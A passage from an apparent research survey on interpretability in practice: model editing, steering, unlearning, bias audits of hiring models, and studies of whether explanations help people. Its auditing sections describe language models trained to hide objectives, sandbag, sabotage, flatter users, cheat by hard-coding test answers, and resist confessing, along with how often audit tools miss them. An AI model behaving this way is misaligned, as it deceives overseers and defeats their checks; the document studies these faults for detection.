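Much of the gap arose because the standard tests give the model help it would not get in use. The model produces its answer one piece at a time, but the researchers feed it the correct preceding pieces, even if it got them wrong. They also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. Yang and colleagues found that edited models often repeated or contradicted themselves when allowed to continue. One correctly answered "April 1st" but then wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. For ROME on Llama-3-8b,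 letting the model finish its answer lowered accuracy from 95% to 48% when the prompt contained only the question, and from 78% to 56% when it also contained instructions.

ROME's advantage over fine-tuning also mostly disappeared when Yang and colleagues compared it with FT-M, a newer fine-tuning method, on three models. ROME scored 69% to FT-M's 56% on Llama-3-8b, but was slightly behind on the other two. On reworded questions, FT-M did at least slightly better on all three. The explanation behind ROME had led to better edits than the fine-tuning methods of 2022 produced, but not to consistently better edits than FT-M's.

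Companies would also need to edit the same model many times, as people find errors. After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate across the six methods was about 10%, and ROME's was 0.1% on each of the three models. FT-M still got 40.5% of the edited facts right on average, but on Llama-3-8b it preserved only 0.4% of the unrelated answers checked. GRACE, which keeps the new facts in an added module, preserved every unrelated answer but got only about 2% of the edited facts right.

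ROME's formula shows how this could happen even if each edit is nearly harmless. Suppose an edit shifts an unrelated output by 1% of the size of the intended change. If the shifts are in unrelated directions, 1,000 of them add up to about 32%. Yang and colleagues also saw later edits undo earlier ones when they made 100 edits to Llama-3-8b with MEMIT, in batches of 20. Success on the first batch started high but fell sharply as they added more batches.

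These results give the engineer a reason to test the edited model on complete ratings of real applications, and to test it again after each later edit. In 2026, Orgad and colleagues still described targeted edits as "not yet fully practical", although they consider such edits among the most useful things interpretability could offer.

### Steering with and without explanations

An engineer can steer a model by changing its activations while it runs, instead of changing its weights. Sparse autoencoders seemed well suited to this because they supply many labelled directions. For example, strengthening a direction labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" should make the model write about the bridge.

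*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods with ordinary ways of controlling a model. It tests them on two layers in each of two Gemma models from Google, with 500 concepts per layer drawn from the labels of autoencoder features. In the detection task, a method has to recognise whether a text contains a concept, including in difficult cases where a related word appears in another sense. In the steering task, the model has to answer an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer.

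A language model scores each steered answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score is again the harmonic mean:

3/(1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't do well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge".

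Prompting was the best method for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did worse at both steering and detecting concepts than difference-in-means, a much simpler method that was among the best at detection. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activations without the concept from the average with it, much as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction from labelled examples for both detecting and steering, and was competitive with the best methods on both tasks.

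An accurate probe doesn't always provide a direction that can be used to steer the model. Joshi and colleagues point to cases where steering along an accurate probe's direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that autoencoders scored low partly because *AxBench* relied on labels written by language models. They instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features active on posts with a given tag and rarely on others, kept those that also passed a test of their influence on the output, and took the 50 best matches. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature.

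Autoencoders then came close to LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning, but still not to prompting. The features also had a surprisingly strong effect on the text's topic when the researchers left out the test of influence, so a good label can tell an engineer something about what a feature does. But choosing the 50 best matches favours concepts that the autoencoder represents well. An engineer usually starts with a particular concept, such as the college's accreditation, and the autoencoder may have no good feature for it.

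Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. The objection matters when judging how much researchers understand about a network, but the engineer wants whatever works. She may still have a reason to avoid prompting, since users can sometimes bypass instructions with carefully written input. *AxBench* does not test whether steering is harder to bypass.

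### Changing an answer and removing knowledge

The engineer can propose an edit from a partial explanation because she can test the result and restore the old weights if it fails. As the earlier calculation showed, the threshold for this reversible step is low. The threshold rises once the company uses the edited model on real applicants, because restoring the old weights would not give them the interviews they had already missed.

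A claim that a model no longer has some knowledge or ability is much harder to support. People make such claims about unlearning, which aims to remove private data or dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Suppose a former applicant asks the company to delete her home address from the hiring model. The engineer finds an edit that makes the model give a different address when someone asks for the applicant's. The edit has changed the model's answer, but the original address may still be in the network.

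The editing experiments give good reasons to suspect that the old information is still in the model after an edit. If an edit at layer 6 can outweigh what layers 16 to 20 contribute, it may leave the contents of those layers intact. ROME edits don't work in reverse, so someone might recover the applicant's name by asking who lives at the address. Cohen and colleagues also found that, in about a fifth of the ripple questions an edited LLaMA answered wrongly, it gave the old answer.

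Tracing does not solve the problem either. Hase and colleagues found that tracing results were almost no use in predicting which edits would work, even when the task was to erase a fact, where knowing its location ought to help. They also judged erasure only by how much less probable the right answer became, which is far short of removing the fact.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. If the company only wants to stop the model from giving recruiters the address unasked, it can test thousands of ordinary prompts and report how often the address appears. If it plans to publish the weights, it has to consider people who will search for a prompt that reveals the address, train a probe to read it from the activations, or retrain the model to recover it. The engineer can try all of these herself, and a single success would refute the claim that the address is gone. If they all fail,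 a method she didn't try might still work. To rule that out, she would need an explanation that accounts for every way the network could produce the address, which causal tracing does not provide.

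## Trials that audit models for bias and hidden objectives

An auditor, unlike the engineer, has to report on the model as it is. She can measure an average disparity with just a large enough sample, but to identify its cause she has to intervene and rule out other causes. To report that the model is free of some fault, she has to know how often her methods would have found the fault if it were there. Researchers can measure that rate only on models whose faults they already know, usually because they planted them.

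### Measuring a disparity

Suppose the auditor collects the model's decisions on 10,000 applications from women and 10,000 from men, and the model invites about half of each group to an interview. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two rates is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/10,000 + 0.5 × 0.5/10,000) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points. If the model invites 51% of the men and 48% of the women, the true gap is probably between 1.6 and 4.4 points. The auditor doesn't need to look inside the network for this. Her question is about an average over many applications, and a figure with a stated margin answers it completely.

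She can get a smaller margin by submitting each application twice, once under a woman's name and once under a man's. Only the pairs with different decisions then add to the uncertainty. If the decisions differ in 5.4% of pairs, as Gao and colleagues found for GPT-3.5-turbo, the margin for 10,000 pairs is about 1.96 × √(0.054/10,000), or 0.5 percentage points. This method measures only the effect of the name, whereas the gap in interview rates between real male and female applicants also includes the effects of other differences, such as career breaks.

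Neither margin covers the choice of test conditions. Karvonen and Marks instructed models not to discriminate, using four different wordings, and this kept the gaps small on simple prompts. But when they added a description of Meta's company culture and asked for a plain yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering. An auditor could test one of these setups on a million applications, get a tiny margin of error, and still be wrong about the others. She also can't assume the direction of the bias, because the gaps Karvonen and Marks found consistently favoured women, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men in the tests by Gao and colleagues.

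### Finding the cause

Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases such as "people from all backgrounds" in Meta's description of its culture were causing the gap. They deleted all such phrases, but the gap stayed about the same size. This ruled out one cause without identifying the right one. Orgad and colleagues consider such partial results useful for deciding what to try next.

In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks took résumés without names and gave each candidate an affiliation with either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Several open models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. This could be a response to race, but colleges also differ in prestige, region and academic focus, and counting outcomes for these four colleges could not separate those causes. The researchers had already used invented scenarios unrelated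 to these colleges to find a direction for race in each model's activations. When they neutralised that direction, most of the gap between the colleges disappeared.

That would be surprising if the models had only been responding to prestige. It is better evidence about the cause than the gap alone, though not conclusive, because the direction may also encode things correlated with race. The intervention's side effects were fairly small. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, and the average acceptance rate in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8%. The study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and its prompts mostly left out detailed job descriptions, so an employer would have to repeat the tests on its own vacancies.

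A model might also be oversensitive to changes in general. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models for ranking applicants can react about as strongly to non-demographic changes as to demographic ones. So an auditor who replaces Susan with Peter should also replace Susan with another woman's name and see how often that changes the decision.

Random oversensitivity can explain why decisions change often, but not why they mostly change in one direction. GPT-3.5-turbo treated the man and the woman differently in 2,577 pairs, and it favoured the man in 1,750 of them. If the direction were random, it would have favoured him in roughly 1,240 to 1,340.

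Researchers can also intervene on the network when the input doesn't mention the attribute. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, to invent patients with particular illnesses. Of the patients it invented with multiple sclerosis, 94% were female, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. They then recorded the activations of one MLP on the word "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male", at least doubled them, and inserted them where the model reads the end of the illness's name. With this change, every patient the model invented was male. For race, changing one layer had a weaker effect, and changing several neighbouring layers together worked better, which suggests that the model spreads information about race across more layers.

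Ahsan and colleagues next took 1,000 hospital notes about women with anxiety, replaced the words that revealed the patient's sex, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. They assigned a sex or a race by patching and compared the answers. In a separate test, they simply stated the attribute in the prompt:

| Gap in predicted risk of depression | By patching | Stated in the prompt |
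|---|---|---|
| Female minus male | 3.5 points (± 2.2) | 3.6 points |
| Black minus White | 8.25 points (± 5.8) | 4.3 points |

The two methods agree on the direction of the gaps and on the size of the gap for sex, but the patched gap for race is almost twice as large. Ahsan and colleagues use patching partly because a model may not reveal a bias when the prompt mentions race explicitly, which could explain the difference. But they also doubled the patched activations, which may not match how strongly the model would represent race when reading a real patient's notes. The uncertainty is also large. Their results are therefore good evidence that this model's representation of race can affect a medical judgement, but rather weak evidence of how much it does.

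Sometimes the most useful explanation of a model's bias is in its training data. *EIS II*, a blog post on interpretability for engineers, illustrates this with a fictional story based on a 2015 scandal in which Google's image software labelled Black people as gorillas. Alice, a researcher, identifies neurons that seem responsible and develops a detailed account of the mechanism. Someone edits the model accordingly, and it starts labelling gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data and sees that it includes very few Black people. Retraining on better data mostly fixes the problem. A commenter notes that Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. Because the story is invented, it isn't evidence of how often Bob's approach would work better, but an auditor who can see the training data should check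 it before studying the neurons.

### Explanations tested on planted faults

So far the auditor has known which attribute to test. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations can reveal a fault that nobody has thought of. They trained image classifiers to rely on a meaningless signal. For a classifier that estimated age from hand X-rays, for example, they added a hospital's tag to every training image of a child before puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag to other images changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

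They then compared each model's saliency maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Identical maps score 1, and random images score close to 0. On X-rays with the tag, maps for the faulty model scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, but maps for a sound model, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A map that highlights the tag may therefore not confirm an engineer's suspicion that the model relies on it. In a similar test with photographs of dogs, the simplest method scored 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the sound one, so its maps pointed to the tag slightly more clearly when the model wasn't using it.

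An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag will mostly look at X-rays without it. On those X-rays, three of the four methods produced maps for the faulty and sound models that were not very similar (0.35 to 0.39). *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown faults of this kind. But to detect the fault from this difference, the engineer would need a sound model to compare with, and she usually has only one model. She would also need to know how much the maps of two sound models differ.

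Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog classifier. People who weren't warned about possible false signals gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 when they saw any of three kinds of explanation, and 4 when they saw none. The explanations may have made people more cautious, but people still didn't clearly reject the model, and one kind of explanation lowered the rating of a sound model just as much. Among those who were warned, only people using TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as a stripe pattern, affects the output, so it can't help with a concept the user doesn't think of.

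### A classifier that hides its bias

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) examined what happens when, unlike in those experiments, the owner of a biased classifier is trying to mislead the engineer. LIME and SHAP are popular attribution methods that alter the facts of a case and record how the output changes. The researchers built classifiers that discriminated as much as possible on real records but looked harmless in the explanations these methods produced. One labelled criminal defendants in Florida as high or low risk purely by race.

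On a model built to fool it, LIME ranked an irrelevant, made-up feature as most important in every test case, in place of race. The version built to fool SHAP succeeded in 84% of cases. Both methods depend on artificial cases, so their explanations may be accurate for those cases but wrong for real people.

A simple comparison of the classifier's decisions for Black and other defendants would have exposed its bias. The version that fooled LIME made exactly the same decisions on real records as the openly racist original, so the gap would have been large. An auditor who suspects racial discrimination should therefore compare outcomes by race, and should not accept a company's attribution scores as a substitute.

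### Auditing games

Counting doesn't help an auditor who doesn't know what to count. A developer may worry that its model secretly favours some group's interests, or deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities (sandbagging). In an auditing game, one team plants a fault like these in a model, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by Marks and colleagues, who trained a model to exploit flaws in how its trainers scored it and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of four teams found the objective. This shows that people can uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide, but it is very weak evidence of how often they would, since three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true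 rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder game, with ten models and a single team of auditors. The auditors could not identify the sandbaggers from the models' outputs alone. The researchers say they can't estimate a detection rate, because a team can't play again once it knows the answers. Several methods, including sparse autoencoders, looked promising in tests after the game, but the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging, and they accept that these results are not strong evidence that the methods would have won the game.

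### Automated auditors and their detection rates

A language model can play the same auditing game many times without remembering the answers from earlier rounds. An agent described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with each model.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or made-up documents that describe the model as behaving that way, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This gave four versions for each behaviour, or 56 models in total. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set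 of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

Some of the tools were black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. Others were white-box, meaning they read or change the model's activations. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. This black-box tool has a second language model write many varied openings of texts, which the target model then continues. The next two tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, were also black-box and used a second model to write the prompts.

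The white-box tools did less well, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall. A tool that steered models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

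White-box tools sometimes helped a great deal. One model criticized proposed AI laws but not other regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed it features related to regulation and criticism of government. It then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias became clear. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, and in 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools.

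The agent sometimes missed a fault even when a tool gave it relevant evidence. One model cheated at programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. So the low scores of white-box tools are partly due to the agent using them badly, and a better agent might do more with the same features.

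*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a newer tool, a small add-on that trains a model to report behaviours it has learned, and claims that it beats every earlier black-box and white-box tool on the same 56 models. Results for activation oracles are less encouraging. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues report that existing oracles give vague answers and make things up, and that their own changes improved the oracles' abilities only slightly. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Karvonen and colleagues also found in 2026 that the oracles gave auditing agents no clear advantage.

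Internal evidence works better than black-box evidence when a model conceals something confidently. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tests whether detectors can tell a model that hides an answer from one that doesn't know it. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random case of hiding above a random case of ignorance, so guessing scores 0.5. A detector that read the activations scored 0.718, and the best black-box detector scored 0.645. On two models from other researchers, which hid their knowledge by giving hesitant wrong answers, the two kinds of detector did about equally well, and combining them worked best (0.93 and 0.90). The black-box detector can pick up hesitation from outside, but when a model hides an answer without hesitating, it does little better than guessing, while the internal detector still works.

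Orgad and colleagues doubt that black-box testing alone can rule out a hidden trigger, and they are probably right. Two methods from 2026 try to find hidden behaviour without requiring auditors to know its trigger or explain its mechanism. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless text. The copy learns the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one, so the two models' activations differ most on prompts close to the trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) instead retrains a few of the suspect model's parameters on a small fixed set of examples, which can make the hidden behaviour appear. Both methods work in controlled tests, but the second still needs to be compared with other auditing methods.

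### What a clean audit is worth

An auditor can establish that a fault exists without knowing how often her methods succeed. The sparse autoencoder gave only a partial picture of the model biased against AI regulation, and the agent missed the fault in half of its attempts. But if anyone can reproduce the answers that reveal a fault, failed attempts don't weaken that evidence. Similarly, a gap in interview rates well outside the margin of error establishes a disparity, even if the auditor has tested only one type of vacancy and can't explain the cause.

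The finding must be well supported. If the auditor tests many types of vacancy, some will show a gap by chance, so she should repeat those tests on new applications. She should treat an activation oracle's reports as leads to check against the model's behaviour. A claim that the model has an objective it hasn't yet acted on is much harder to support, because there is no behaviour to check.

A report that nothing is wrong depends heavily on the detection rate. Suppose the probability that the hiring model has a certain kind of hidden fault is π before the audit, and that the audit would detect such a fault with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a fault is

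π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π).

With π at 20%, this gives:

| Detection rate | Probability of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 22%, the average for the hardest group of models in *AuditBench* | 16% |
| 58%, the best tool's average over all the models | 10% |
| 99.6% | 0.1% |

The company that wanted to publish its weights needed 99.9% confidence in its explanation. To be equally confident that the fault was absent, it would need the detection rate in the last row. Even the 58% is generous, because it counts an investigation as a success when one of ten guesses is right, and a real auditor would still have to find out which one. All 56 models had a planted fault, so these figures don't measure how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model.

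Repeating the audit with the same tool would help the company less than independent attempts would, because the tool tends to miss the same faults each time. Five independent attempts, each with a 58% chance of success, would find nearly 99% of faults. In the extreme case, where the tool finds the same 58% of faults every time, five attempts would still find only 58%.

Using different tools helps more. Petri is an automated auditor that Anthropic has used on its own models before release. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent Petri's transcripts, the agent did slightly worse overall than by conversation alone. But with the transcripts, it found a model's habit of agreeing with users who are wrong in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 by conversation alone. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, it succeeded 37 times with the transcripts and 60 times by conversation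 alone.

### Planted and natural faults

These detection rates are for faults that researchers planted. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic report training three models to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. The researchers conclude that their audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. But three successes out of three only show, with 95% confidence, that the detection rate is above about 37%. The researchers also didn't train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result doesn't extend to a model that does hide it.

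How researchers plant a fault can matter as much as the fault itself. The average success rate in *AuditBench* was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise concludes that how easy a planted fault is to interpret depends strongly on the training method. The best tool in *AuditBench* worked especially well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, probably because asking such a model to continue a text can make it produce something like those documents. A fault that develops during ordinary training may not leave such a trace. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their brief, narrow training may change a small and easily readable part of the network, whereas a natural fault could be more spread out.

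Natural faults can also be easier to find, because models are not trained to hide most of them. Karvonen and Marks, for example, measured racial gaps that nobody had planted or trained the models to hide. They found these gaps by using realistic prompts and comparing interview rates.

To estimate how often she would detect the kind of fault that worries her in the hiring model, an auditor could have a colleague plant such faults in copies of it. The colleague would train the copies to mark down graduates of various colleges, using several training methods, and mix them with unaltered copies. The auditor would then audit all the copies without knowing which were altered, and count her false alarms as well as her misses. If she found all of 60 planted faults, the rule of three would put her miss rate at no more than about 5%. To support a detection rate of 99.6%, she would have to find about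 750 without a miss. Even then, the result would apply only to faults that resemble the planted ones.

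## Studies of whether explanations help people rely on outputs correctly

An explanation helps a recruiter decide whether to accept a model's rating if it makes her more likely to accept the rating when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers test this by giving people advice from a model, with or without an explanation, and counting their mistakes. Explanations usually help little in these studies, and in several they made people agree with the model more often even when it was wrong.

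### Warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes trust, an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, the model's ability to do what the user relies on it to do. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. If the recruiter trusts the rating tool because its screens look professional, her trust is unwarranted even if the model is good. She would trust the tool just as much if the company replaced the model with a worse one.

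Jacovi and colleagues describe a test of whether a model's quality causes people to trust it. Researchers measure how much people trust the model, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. If trust doesn't change, the model's quality did not cause it.

Most experiments measure something simpler, which is whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Suppose the tool makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations about interviews, of which 80 are right, and the recruiter decides whether to follow each one:

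| | Right recommendations she follows | Wrong recommendations she follows | Her correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| With explanations | 78 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 80 |

With explanations, she follows the tool's recommendations 96 times instead of 80, and she would probably say in a survey that she trusts it more. But she makes as many mistakes as before, and nearly all of them now come from following the tool when it is wrong. We can't judge whether an explanation worked from a rise in stated trust, because her stated trust would also rise if she had followed only the right recommendations more often.

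Jessica Hullman, who worked with Guo on valuing explanations by the decisions they improve, objects to counting reliance in this way. In a discussion on a statistics blog, she imagines a person who accepts a model's answer because they correctly judge that the model is more likely to be right than they are. If the answer turns out to be wrong, most researchers would record overreliance, even though the person made the best decision they could. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) separates outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the answer was right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the model was more likely than the person to be right. Hullman's objection matters less when researchers compare two groups who see the same answers, since an explanation that leaves the number of correct decisions unchanged has not improved those decisions.

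### A model with nothing hidden

If people see the model itself, they can't be misled by an unfaithful explanation of it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model multiplied numbers describing each apartment by fixed weights and added up the results. Some people saw these weights and others saw only the predicted price. The researchers also varied whether the model used two of these numbers or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments and, in nearly every case, the same predictions.

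In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the inside of the two-fact model were better at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. Following it more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added \$350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see this figure made estimates closer to the inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

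People with more to read probably overlooked the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual. The note helped them more than a complete and exact account of the model did, and it essentially removed the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings.

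The first experiment also shows why researchers should not rely on what people say about their confidence in a model. People who saw the inside of the two-fact model reported slightly more confidence in it than people given the eight-fact black box reported in theirs, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment, so it may have been due to chance.

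### Whether a team can beat both its members

In many studies that seem to favour explanations, the model was much better at the task than the people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 51% of the time, the model alone 87%, and people with the model's help 75%. The help raised people's accuracy, but accepting all of the model's answers would have raised it more.

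Bansal and colleagues therefore looked for complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone. They chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people. The tasks were to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, and to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 in each condition passed the screening. Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

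On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model alone 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time, not a significant difference. On all three tasks, people working with the model were more accurate than either alone, but adding explanations never improved accuracy significantly.

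When the researchers separated the cases the model got right from those it got wrong, they saw the same pattern as in the table above. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to be wary of the model there because its mistakes were easy to spot.

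On the logic questions, people who saw explanations written by an expert were about as accurate as those who saw just the model's answer and confidence, but more of them rated the model's help as useful (63% versus 45%). The expert's explanations also covered a second answer when the model was unsure.

### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain, rather than being incurably inclined to believe a plausible explanation. Suppose 1 in 10 of a hiring tool's recommendations is wrong, and acting on a wrong one wastes 100 minutes of the recruiter's time. A check that catches every mistake then saves her an average of 10 minutes per recommendation. If checking means spending 15 minutes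 reading the application, she does better to accept the recommendation unchecked, but an explanation that cuts the check to 5 minutes makes it worthwhile.

The same calculation implies that explanations must be quicker to check when the model is more accurate. If only 1 recommendation in 100 is wrong, checking each one saves an average of 1 minute, so a 5-minute check is no longer worthwhile.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, which took more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced this overreliance. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand, and people also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid them more for right ones. Some of the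 earlier disappointing results may therefore come from explanations that took as much effort to check as the task itself.

Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. They also think most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. A maze solution is unusually easy to verify, because anyone can trace the proposed route and see whether it reaches the exit. When the tool gives a lack of sales experience as the reason for a 4, the recruiter can confirm in seconds that the application lists none. But that only verifies a fact about the application. Whether the applicant deserved a 4 depends on how well she would do the job, which the recruiter may not know for a year, if ever.

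If Fok and Weld are right, an explanation can serve this purpose without being faithful to the network. A correct proof shows that a mathematical answer is right even if the model reached it another way. Zerilli takes a more moderate position in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, arguing that an explanation can often let people judge whether a decision is justified without being complete or realistic, provided that it tracks the system's behaviour. But the engineer could not use the proof to edit the network, and the recruiter needs a faithful explanation when she has no independent way to check the rating.

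### Results from 2025 and 2026

Those experiments used simple classifiers or simulated advice, but language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such an argument describes why the answer is supposed to be correct, which may not be why the model gave it. In its experiments, explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong.

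Providing sources increased people's reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced their reliance on wrong ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies than when they saw a consistent explanation or none. Both results fit the verification hypothesis. Readers can check a claim against a source, and they can tell from a contradiction that something is wrong without any outside knowledge. A wrong explanation that is fluent and consistent gives them neither a source to check nor a contradiction to notice.

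For classifiers, the best summary is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, drew on 27 articles, and his comparison of AI advice with and without explanations covers 7,706 people. He measured effects by the standardised mean difference,

(average score with explanations − average score without)/(standard deviation of the scores),

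with a small correction for sample size. Explanations improved performance by 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.16. If people's accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points, this would be an improvement of about 0.9 points.

Even that small average may be too high, because the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with the highest. Explained advice improved performance by 0.52 compared with no advice, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice rather than the explanation. Haag found no significant difference among explanations that score the input's features, those that give similar examples and those that describe what would have changed the output. However, results varied between studies, so explanations may still be useful in some settings.

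One such setting may be where people learn whether their decisions were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed 74 studies and found that people and models together tended to outperform either alone in studies where people received both explanations and feedback on outcomes. This could be because feedback teaches people which explanations to distrust. But a comparison between studies can't show that the explanations were responsible. Bansal and colleagues gave everyone in their review tasks immediate feedback, and the teams without explanations did just as well. A recruiter rarely gets such feedback, since she never finds out how the applicants she rejected would have performed.

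### Calibrated confidence

Confidence was the cheaper alternative in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, and it is useful only if the numbers mean what they appear to mean. A model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence p,

P(the answer is right, given that the stated confidence is p) = p.

Suppose the tool makes ten recommendations, five with 80% confidence and five with 60%. If it is calibrated, about four of the first five should be right, and about three of the second five. A recruiter with time to check only five should check the second group, which should contain about two of the three expected mistakes.

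Another tool might state 70% confidence in all ten recommendations and also get seven right. It is just as well calibrated, but it gives her no reason to check one recommendation before another. If she checks five at random, she will find 1.5 of the three mistakes on average. To help her choose what to check, confidence has to be calibrated and also higher for answers that are more likely to be right.

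Ten predictions are far too few to establish calibration. A tool that is right only 60% of the time will get at least eight out of ten right about once in six attempts, so it could pass such a test while claiming 80% confidence. Calibration also depends on the input distribution, so a tool calibrated on ordinary vacancies may be badly overconfident about unusual ones.

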